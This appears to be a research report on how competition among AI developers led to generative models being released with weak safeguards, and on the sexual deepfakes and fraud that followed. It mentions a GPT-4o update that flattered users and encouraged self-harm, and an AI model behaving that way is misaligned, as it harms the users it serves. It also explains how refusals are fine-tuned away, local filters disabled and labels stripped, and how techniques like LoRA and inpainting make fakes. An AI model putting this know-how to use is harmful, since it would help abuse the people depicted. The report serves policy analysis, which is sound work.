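# Competition between AI developers, generative models released with weak safeguards, and the misuse that followed

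## What safeguards are and how models are released

Generative AI models are trained on very large collections of existing material and produce text, images, video or speech on request. Most people use them for ordinary work or amusement, but some use them to make sexual fakes of other people, impersonate someone to steal money, or help break into computers. The difficulty of such misuse depends partly on the safeguards the developer builds into a model and partly on how the developer releases it.

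OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and kept it on its own computers. Users sent in a description and got back a picture, and OpenAI could check both and close the account of anyone who abused the service. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which did much the same job. But this time, as Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a strong enough graphics card could download it and run it at home.

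Stability AI published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so its developer cannot monitor its use or recall it. A hosted model runs on the company's computers, where the company can filter, monitor and change it after release. People who have a model's weights often fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose, and share the fine-tuned variant on model distribution platforms such as Civitai and Hugging Face. A safeguard is any measure by a developer that makes a model harder to misuse.

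### Kinds of misuse

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, including leaked photographs and synthetic pictures. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, and AI-generated CSAM is the portion made with generative models. Nudify apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues place these apps at the end of a supply chain in which a developer publishes model weights, a platform distributes them, hobbyists make specialised variants, and an app maker adds a simple interface.

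In impersonation fraud, a criminal steals from a victim by posing as someone the victim trusts, such as a relative, an employer or a bank. A cloned voice or a fake video makes the impersonation more convincing.

### The safeguards, from training data to labels

A developer can filter the training data before training a model. A model trained on few sexual images is bad at making them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company did this. Staff collected a few hundred examples of images to keep and images to remove, trained a classifier on them, had people label the difficult cases, and ran the resulting classifier on hundreds of millions of images. They set it to catch nearly all the unwanted images, even though it would also remove many acceptable ones, because it is much easier to train a model on something later than to remove something it has learned.

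The filter removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. It also removed images of women more often than images of men, making captions containing "woman" 14% rarer and captions containing "man" 6% rarer. When OpenAI compared two test models on the prompt "a ceo", the one trained on filtered data produced almost only images of men. OpenAI corrected this by weighting the remaining images. If a kind of image was four times likelier to appear in the unfiltered data than in the filtered data, each remaining example counted four times in training. The weighting brought the frequencies of both words back to within about 1% of their original levels. OpenAI still loosened the filters for the successor model, to gain more training data and reduce bias against images of women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

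Filtering a language model's training data can take little computing power. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run that followed, though it too removed many harmless documents. Time is the bigger worry, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed, and then have to start again.

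Filtering training data remains more effective than any other safeguard after a model's weights are published, because users cannot extract knowledge the model never learned. Casper and colleagues find that it works better for whole technical fields, such as the biology behind weapons, than for simple tendencies like abusive language. One attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, had little effect. Users can also restore missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model or just by supplying a textbook with the question.

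Some dangerous skills draw on much of the same knowledge as useful ones, as hacking does with secure programming. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. On an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the gain over the previous model.

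Next, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. This takes a lot of human labour, and the raters are often inconsistent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also describes a general trade-off between safety and usefulness, which gives companies a commercial reason to make safeguards weaker. Refusals are unreliable even on hosted models, where attackers who get ten tries at wording a malicious input succeed about half the time.

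Once a model's weights are public, refusal training is hardly an obstacle, because fine-tuning can undo it. Fine-tuning can also undo "unlearning", a family of methods that try to erase dangerous knowledge after training. Bengio and colleagues report reversals with fewer than 100 examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the sturdiest defences that outside testers have checked withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, but even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to remove the refusals and upload the modified model for others to download it. Thousands of these modified text models already exist.

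Testing before release mainly takes time, so developers cut it short first when a launch date is fixed. Testers ask for forbidden things, look for ways around the refusals and measure how much the model could help a criminal. They can test a hosted model exactly as the public will use it. An open-weight model needs a harder test because the public can alter it, so testers also have to fine-tune it maliciously themselves and check what it will then do. Few developers report doing this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published such tests before release. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video generators.

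Testing a model also protects people only if someone acts on the results. British and American government testers examined Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot published the weights afterwards, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

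Filters on a hosted model can check what users type and what the model returns. They have to run on every request, and they sometimes block harmless content or let harmful content through. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that a filter may be unable to distinguish sexual content from innocent nudity, or consensual from non-consensual images. The second failure matters a great deal for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because what makes it wrong is the lack of consent, which the image may not show. Blocking sensitive topics entirely can also exclude whole groups of people.

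Filters of this kind are not effective safeguards for openly released models, because users can delete them. Stability AI included a safety classifier with Stable Diffusion, but its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, told users that the classifier's parameters "can be readily adjusted".

A company that hosts a model can also control use through accounts, by verifying an email address or identity, capping the number of outputs, keeping logs and suspending users. Each extra step at sign-up presumably turns some customers away, reviewing suspicious accounts takes staff, and close monitoring intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. The company loses these controls when people download the model and run it themselves. The licence may still explicitly forbid harmful uses, but the company has little chance of enforcing it if it cannot see how people use the model.

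The last safeguard is to label the output with metadata that record how a file was made, or with watermarks, which are patterns hidden in pixels, sound or word choice. Labeling takes engineering effort and may degrade the output. Bengio and colleagues note that fairly simple processing can remove or forge labels. Users of open-weight models can also switch off any watermark that relies on separate code during generation, though watermarks trained into the weights last longer. Labels help platforms and investigators trace material, but they do less for victims, because a fake nude humiliates the person in it even if it is labeled, and someone who answers a phone call from a cloned voice sees no label.

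### From withheld to downloadable

Solaiman arranges the ways of releasing a model along a scale of six levels. The last column below follows from who holds the weights.

| Option | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few selected results | Google's Imagen | Everything |
| Staged | Access that widens step by step | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Whatever it has not yet published |
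| Hosted | A website or app for sending requests | Midjourney | All access |
| Programming interface (API) | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | All access |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | Only its own download page |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J | Only its own download page |

Specialists call the middle of this scale, where the developer hosts the model, structured access. People use the model through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut people off. Developers have mostly chosen the level of access themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes putting regulators in charge of the tiers instead. In at least one recent case, a government intervened. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*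 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, it limited a preview to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities.

Staged release means widening access step by step while watching for misuse, so its effectiveness depends on how good that monitoring is. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four successive sizes over nine months in 2019, while it and outside partners studied the risks. Stability AI also began with hosted access to Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, also 12 days later. Solaiman estimates that serious research on social harms takes weeks or months, sometimes years, so 12 days is long enough to find obvious faults but little else.

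### What a developer can undo

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

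Taking an open-weight model off the main platforms makes it harder to find, even though existing copies still work. Withdrawing a hosted feature does not remove the pictures people have already made with it. The permanence of open weights also has benefits. No company can take the model away from people who use it well, and outside researchers can examine it freely, as they did with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

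Since nobody can reverse an open release, arguments about one often focus on marginal risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as how much a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Moonshot reasoned in roughly this way when it said it had cut the hacking material so that its model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. The resulting 81% was below the 85.7% it measured for a rival open model from DeepSeek, so by that comparison Kimi K3.1 Pro added little risk. But small increases add up, as the same report warns. If every developer compares its model only with the latest competitor, overall risk can rise a long way without any single release adding much.

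Marginal risk depends on substitution, where users move to another tool when the one they wanted is restricted, withheld or delayed. It also depends on the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and in open-weight ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at "only several months". These figures describe the most advanced open models. The most downloaded open models vary so widely in ability that *Beyond the Binary* argues against judging them as a single class.

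### Speed, safeguards and weights are separate decisions

A company can release a model early, release it with weak safeguards, or release its weights, and it can do any one of these without the others. GPT-2 became available to download, but slowly. Kimi K3.1 Pro combined open weights with filtered training. Grok is a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Kamachee and colleagues note that users made non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) with its image editing on a large scale in late December 2025, without needing to download the model. Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion both through its own website, DreamStudio, and as a free download, so any filter on the website applied only to people who used the website. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) uses this case to distinguish releasing a model from running a service on it.

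Delaying a launch by a few months reduces misuse only if the developer spends the time on testing or filtering, or if potential victims, platforms and police use it to prepare. The owner of a hosted service can replace poor filters the week after launch if it chooses to. A developer that releases open weights has to build nearly all the protection it will ever provide into the model before uploading it.

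## Why competition can push firms to release with weak safeguards

Safeguards take staff time and computing power, and they lose a developer some customers. A company with no rivals can accept these losses and keep its market, but when a company has rivals, the customers it turns away may go to them instead.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms sell image generators in a market worth 100, which they split evenly if both use safeguards or both skip them. Safeguards cost a firm 10. If only one firm skips them, it takes 20 in sales from the other, either because it launches sooner or because some customers want pictures that the other firm's filters block. Each firm that skips safeguards incurs a penalty, L, in fines, lawsuits and lost reputation. These numbers are invented to show the pattern.

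| | Firm B uses safeguards | Firm B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses safeguards | A earns 40, B earns 40 | A earns 20, B earns 70 − L |
| Firm A skips them | A earns 70 − L, B earns 20 | A earns 50 − L, B earns 50 − L |

If firm B uses safeguards, firm A earns 40 by using them too and 70 − L by skipping them. If B skips them, A earns 20 with safeguards and 50 − L without. In both cases, A earns more by skipping safeguards when L is below 30, so its best choice does not depend on what B does.

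With a penalty of 5, both firms skip safeguards and earn 45 each, more than the 40 each would earn if both used them. Only outsiders lose, such as the people in the fake pictures. With a penalty of 20, both firms still skip safeguards, but each earns only 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm makes its best choice given what the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had used safeguards. With a penalty of 35, skipping safeguards costs a firm more than it brings in, so both firms use them.

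A monopolist in the same market would add safeguards once the penalty exceeded their cost of 10. Competition raises that threshold to 30, the cost plus the 20 in sales at stake. So competition changes the outcome only when the penalty is between 10 and 30, because below 10 a firm would skip safeguards even without rivals.

Harm to outsiders and harm from rivalry are therefore different problems. The table includes the harm to someone shown in a sexual deepfake only if a court, a regulator or public anger makes the firm pay for it through L. When L is 5, talks between the two firms achieve nothing, because both are content with the outcome. When L is 20, both would welcome a rule that bound them equally, and might even write it themselves.

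Real firms also face different penalties. Suppose firm A is an established company that would lose 35 by skipping safeguards, and firm B is a start-up that would lose only 5. A uses safeguards and earns 20, while B skips them and earns 65. B's unprotected product has 70% of the market. Competition can therefore make misuse easier even when careful companies don't change their behaviour.

### Getting out of the dilemma

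Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out the general version of this game while at OpenAI. In their terms, a developer cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it does not. If firm A thinks that firm B will cooperate with probability p, then A should cooperate when

p × (A's payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (A's payoff if only A cooperates)

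is greater than

p × (A's payoff if only A defects) + (1 − p) × (A's payoff if both defect).

A firm has more reason to cooperate if it trusts the other firm more, gains more when both cooperate, or loses less when it is the only careful one. It also has more reason if it gains less by being careless while the other firm is careful, or if it loses more when both are careless.

Trust alone would not lead the two firms above to use safeguards. With L at 20, firm A expects 20 + 20p from using safeguards and 30 + 20p from skipping them, a difference of 10 whatever the value of p. But suppose each firm would earn an extra 15, for a total of 55, if both used safeguards, perhaps because cautious business customers would then start buying. A would then prefer to use safeguards whenever p was above two-thirds. Trust would matter a great deal in this case, because each firm would want to use safeguards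 only if it thought the other was likely to.

Competing repeatedly can also help firms keep a bargain to use safeguards. Suppose the original game, with L at 20, goes on indefinitely, and each firm uses safeguards until the other skips them, then skips them forever. A firm that breaks the bargain earns 50 instead of 40 once, then 30 instead of 40 in every later round. The bargain therefore holds if each firm cares about all the later rounds together at least as much as the present one. It also requires each firm to see what the other is doing, which is difficult with AI. A rival cannot easily tell how thoroughly a company filtered its training data, and Askell and colleagues point out that when an agreement is vague, it is unclear what counts as breaking it.

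They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market first, do not all race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies pay for most of the harm they cause. In the two-firm example, this means L is high for drug companies. It was low for AI when they wrote in 2019, as little regulation was aimed at AI and it was unclear how existing law applied. A company also cannot pay a penalty larger than its means, so it gives the largest harms too little weight in its decisions.

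Two of Askell and colleagues' assumptions hold less well for the misuse in this report. First, the usual argument that markets reward safety depends on customers wanting safer products and being able to recognise them. A customer who wants a nude picture of a classmate prefers the product with the weaker filter, and the classmate is not a customer. Askell and colleagues recognise that harms can fall on people who did not buy the product, and give facial recognition as an example. Second, their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that later entrants often do better, since these firms can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In those cases, a developer gives up less by taking its time.

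### Races with a single winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied a more extreme contest, in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. When μ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

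When none of the n teams knows its own capability or its rivals', a team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se more to the team than a rival's win would be. But lower safety also makes the team's victory riskier in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams therefore choose s = μ/(en), where the two effects balance, or full safety if that figure is above 1. Having more rivals makes each team less careful because it is less likely to win anyway, so it expects to lose less by making its own victory riskier.

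The authors' formulas also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and e at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks, and a team that can see a rival close behind will give up safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a level of safety in proportion to its lead, so a narrow lead means little safety.

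Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster if teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

The model fits image generators and voice cloning tools badly. Several companies can make money from similar products at once, so a company rarely fails because it released a month after a competitor. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much a company loses by slowing down. Askell and colleagues also discuss perpetual races, in which companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and these fit better.

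But the model also exaggerates a company's reasons to be careful. In the model, a disaster leaves the winning team with nothing, so even a ruthless team has some interest in safety. A company whose generative model produces thousands of sexual fakes may lose nothing unless someone penalizes it. The harm also comes as separate incidents, and the owner of a hosted model could stop many of them after launch. I would not apply the percentages here, but the finding about narrow leads seems likely to hold, since a company with a rival close behind has more customers to lose by waiting.

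### One careless judgement is enough

Weak safeguards can also spread without any rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want only the common good and can each act alone. In an AI version of this case, several developers have similar models, and each estimates whether publishing its model's weights would do more good than harm. The estimates are honest but contain some random error. If publishing is in fact harmful, the developer that most overestimates the benefits will be the one to publish.

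If p is the chance that one developer makes this mistake, the chance that at least one of N developers makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value of publishing is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then publishes wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

Nobody in the model acts out of self-interest, so fines and truces between competitors would not solve this problem. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of the group share their reasoning, defer to the others, or demand a larger margin before acting alone. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should act only if it estimates the benefit to be at least as large as the typical error.

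The effect is strongest for open weights, which nobody can withdraw once released, and weaker for hosted models. It is also weaker if developers make the same mistakes, as they may when they read the same research. If publishing is beneficial, it helps that one bold developer can go ahead while the others hesitate. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* on the whole defends acting alone, and remarks that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

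In the model, publication happens only once, whereas real developers keep releasing new AI models. After the first release, other developers can say the harm is already done. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and regard it as a pretext for a race to the bottom. An honest misjudgement by one developer can therefore give its competitors an excuse to drop safeguards they would otherwise have kept.

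### What companies have said about their rivals

Microsoft and Google opened rival chatbots to the public within weeks of each other in early 2023. In April, The New York Times reported that employees at both companies had raised concerns before the launches. Each company may well have rushed because of the other, but the employees' concerns alone don't show that either would have waited without a rival.

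Reports of hurried testing returned in April 2025, when OpenAI faced criticism for shortening its safety testing and releasing GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*, a news summary from Particle.news. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, OpenAI said it needed automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. It attributed the faster pace to technical advances that let it improve models with less training, and did not mention pressure from rivals in that passage.

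Under the same framework, if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

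The last condition limits how far OpenAI can follow a careless rival, but OpenAI's minimum still falls if the least careful developer lowers its standards. The requirement about overall risk is a stronger protection, but only if OpenAI applies it strictly, because the company makes the assessment itself.

OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had announced a rewrite in August, after finding that its Astra model might cross the framework's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. But in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI applied that threshold to Astra and linked to the April 2025 update.

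Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in February 2026. It had previously committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

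Anthropic gives a "collective action problem" as its reason. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The head of Google DeepMind expressed similar concerns. Firstpost quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

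Some of Anthropic's new commitments closely resemble the theory. They apply to models that could automate its research staff's work or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Armstrong and colleagues' leader behaves in much the same way, using its lead to take more care. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can. This commitment turns Askell and colleagues' trust condition into company policy. Since April the policy has also said that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances.

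These documents show that two leading companies take rivals into account when making safety decisions, but they provide little evidence about deepfakes or scams. OpenAI's framework covers harms that involve thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's covers catastrophic risks and leaves other misuse to separate rules. Of the kinds of misuse discussed here, only serious cyberattacks come close to either policy's scope. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published such frameworks by November 2025, so these two cannot represent the whole industry.

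Companies also have a reason to blame their competitors, because a firm that would have skipped safeguards anyway looks better if it says a rival forced it to. In the two-firm example, a firm facing a penalty of 5 could issue the same statement as a firm facing a penalty of 20, but the statement would be true only for the second firm.

Competition does not always stop a firm from slowing down. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after the concerns about Astra and a breach of Hugging Face's systems, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring also adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI later described the pause as a competitive disadvantage and called for shared rules, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes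 shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. A company that accepts such a disadvantage after a serious security incident may still refuse to do so over a steady flow of sexual fakes, which threaten its own business much less.

### Telling competition apart from other motives

A release with weak safeguards counts as a result of competition if the developer would have used stronger ones had it faced no rivals. Weak safeguards can also have other causes. Some developers believe that everyone should be able to run and study powerful models, as Stability AI's founders argued. Others object to moderation itself, or want the attention and longer visits that looser limits bring. Small teams may have nobody to do the testing. Kamachee and colleagues note that staged release can burden small developers and academics more than it burdens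 large companies.

These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Timing | Internal documents | If rivals become more careful or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Launches move forward, or tests shrink, after a rival's launch | Staff worry about coming second or losing customers | Safeguards improve |
| Belief in openness | The developer publishes on its own schedule | Arguments about access, research and control | The developer still publishes weights |
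| Dislike of moderation | Limits are weak from the start | Objections to filters as censorship | Little changes |
| Pursuit of engagement | Limits loosen when growth slows | Targets for users and time spent | Little changes while loose limits attract users |
| Too few staff | Gaps follow rapid growth or departures | Requests for testers, unfinished tests | Little changes until the company hires |

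Release timing is the easiest evidence of competitive pressure to collect, but also the weakest. Stable Diffusion appeared four months after DALL·E 2, which is consistent with a race, but also with a developer that believed in openness and had only just finished its model. Companies using the same research often reach similar results at about the same time. A launch date is much more informative alongside a record of the company's earlier plan and the tests it dropped when it changed the date.

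Internal documents can supply that record, though outsiders usually see them only through leaks, lawsuits or official investigations. Messages written before a launch are better evidence than explanations given after a scandal. Even then, the motives overlap, since a manager may want more engagement because a rival is growing faster, and a company may be short of safety staff because it moved them to products. Staffing itself can be hard to establish. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains.

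A change among a developer's rivals gives the best evidence that competition led it to release with weak safeguards, because its own beliefs and staff are likely to stay roughly the same. If a company strengthens its filters soon after its main competitor does, competition becomes a more plausible explanation for its earlier weak filters. A company's response to proposed rules is also evidence, because one caught in a prisoner's dilemma should support a strict rule that binds everyone, whereas one that profits from weak safeguards regardless of its rivals should oppose it.

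But rivals often become more careful because a regulator has fined one of them, and other firms also learn from the fine that penalties have risen. In the two-firm example, L rises at the same time as the rival's behaviour changes, so either could explain the improvement. A rival that leaves the market because it ran out of money is a cleaner test, since its departure removes the competition without making weak safeguards more expensive.

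## Openly released image and video models and sexual deepfakes

### The releases of 2022

OpenAI first gave access to DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then added about 1,000 people a week from April 2022, according to the timeline in its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). About 25 outside researchers had tested the model beforehand. They worried most about realistic pictures of people, and advised OpenAI to stop users from generating or uploading lifelike faces. The Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022) reported that OpenAI kept the feature because its technology chief, Mira Murati, thought the company couldn't learn to handle faces safely without it. OpenAI instead told early users not to post such pictures on social media, then dropped that rule in June.

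Other companies soon had similar models. Google Research announced Imagen but released neither its code nor a public demo, citing the risk of misuse. In July Midjourney, a small company, opened its generator to the public with looser content limits, which its chief executive described as "PG-13". On 20 July OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for free on 22 August, after DALL·E and Midjourney had both started charging. Five weeks later OpenAI scrapped its waiting list. By then 1.5 million people were using DALL·E to make 2 million images a day.

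When OpenAI dropped the DALL-E waitlist, it credited stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and did not mention any rival. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022) described the company as joining Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were already open to anyone, and the Post wrote that upstarts had eroded OpenAI's ability to lead by example. The timing is consistent with both explanations. OpenAI had been widening access since April, and it started sending its million invitations a month before Stable Diffusion came out, though in the same month that Midjourney opened. Without an earlier release plan to compare against, nobody outside the company can tell whether competition changed the date.

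OpenAI also began letting people upload and edit photographs with realistic faces that September, against its testers' advice. An artist who worked as a community liaison for the company thought it was finally listening to users who disliked its rules. A company has more reason to listen when those users can switch to a competitor, so this change is somewhat better evidence of competitive pressure than the end of the waiting list.

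Imagen's pictures looked even more realistic than DALL·E 2's, according to a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson in the Taipei Times (2022), but Google still kept the model closed in September, after three competitors had opened theirs to the public. Google resembles the established company in the two-firm example, which has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said he published for the sake of openness. He told Olson that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control these models, and told the Post that OpenAI's restrictions were a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". Publishing was also normal at the universities that some of Stable Diffusion's developers came from. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich with leading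 the work.

Openness also suited Stability AI's business. Giving the model away brought the little-known company a lot of attention, and Mostaque planned to sell special access and licences to generate famous characters. VentureBeat reported that the company raised $101 million after the release. Olson thought a race to be first partly explained the release, and that somebody else would have published a similar model if Stability AI had not. Mostaque made a similar argument when she pointed out the irony of his company's name, answering that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway".

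Belief in openness explains why Stability AI published the weights, but not why it trained the model on sexual images, since in November it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 with open weights and filtered data. Fortune (2022) reported that Mostaque told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images, because allowing both was a recipe for disaster. The same reasoning applied in August, so either Stability AI had not thought it through by then or it did not want to wait, and only the second explanation would involve competition.

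### Why Stable Diffusion's protections failed

Stability AI trained the first versions on LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. Kamachee and colleagues describe it as weakly curated, with a substantial amount of pornography and some child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which researchers documented in 2023. A model that has learned what naked bodies and a particular film star look like can generate nude images of that star, even if its training data contained none. Google had partly trained Imagen on an earlier, smaller LAION collection that it knew contained pornography, but it did not let the public use the model.

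Stable Diffusion's safety classifier checked each image after the model generated it. Stability AI wrote that the classifier would remove outputs that "may not be desired by the model user". This wording suggests the filter was meant to spare users unpleasant surprises rather than protect the people in the pictures. The classifier ran on the user's own computer, so someone who wanted to make a fake nude of an actress could turn it off with a small change to the software.

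The licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and required anyone who shared it to include the licence. A victim or a court could in principle hold a known user to those terms, but Stability AI could not see who was running the model or what they made with it.

Mostaque said that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on the chat service Discord when it would be safe to release the model. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that anyone had tested the model for sexual images of real people. The weights had leaked on the web forum 4chan before the launch, which Mostaque called "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Mind Matters (2022). Some users were already making AI-generated nudes of celebrities. After the launch, Discord users complained about pictures of a teenage actress in swimwear and of the climate activist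 Greta Thunberg in a bikini. Mostaque responded that people who used the technology unethically should be ashamed and take personal responsibility.

DALL·E 2 is a useful comparison because it came out in the same year and had similar capabilities. Researchers got some sexual images past its filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people. So even if competition hurried OpenAI into opening DALL·E to everyone, that probably added little to the sexual deepfakes that followed, which came mainly from models that people could download.

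### From celebrities to private individuals

Sexual deepfakes are older than these models. People had long been able to paste a face onto another body in Photoshop, and software for making fake nudes and face-swapped videos spread from 2017, much of it through the code-sharing site GitHub. But Photoshop took skill and time, and the earlier AI tools often produced obvious fakes and could not put a person into whatever scene the user described.

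Stable Diffusion removed most of those limits for famous people. A model learns a face from captioned photographs, and the web has thousands of these for any film star, so users only had to type the star's name. This didn't work for a classmate or a former partner, who appeared rarely or never in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues report that early misuse focused largely on celebrities.

That changed within weeks, when a personalisation technique called DreamBooth appeared in September 2022. It uses as few as three to five pictures of a person to train the model a little further, so that the model connects an invented word with that person's face. The user can then include the word in a description of any scene, and the model draws the person in it.

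A cheaper technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), made it easier to share the results. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers, called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction, so that the model uses

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 16,000 between them. Only those 16,000 need training, which takes much less memory, and the finished adapter is a small file that anyone with the original model can add to it.

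*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many people who had made adapters of real individuals reported using as few as 20 photographs, and that tutorial writers promised results in about 15 minutes on consumer hardware. Someone with a modest social media account has usually posted more than 20 pictures.

A single fake nude does not require even this. With inpainting, the model redraws only the region of a photograph that the user marks, so the real face remains. This takes no training and only one picture, which can come from a school yearbook or a family album, and the person pictured need not be known to anyone but the user.

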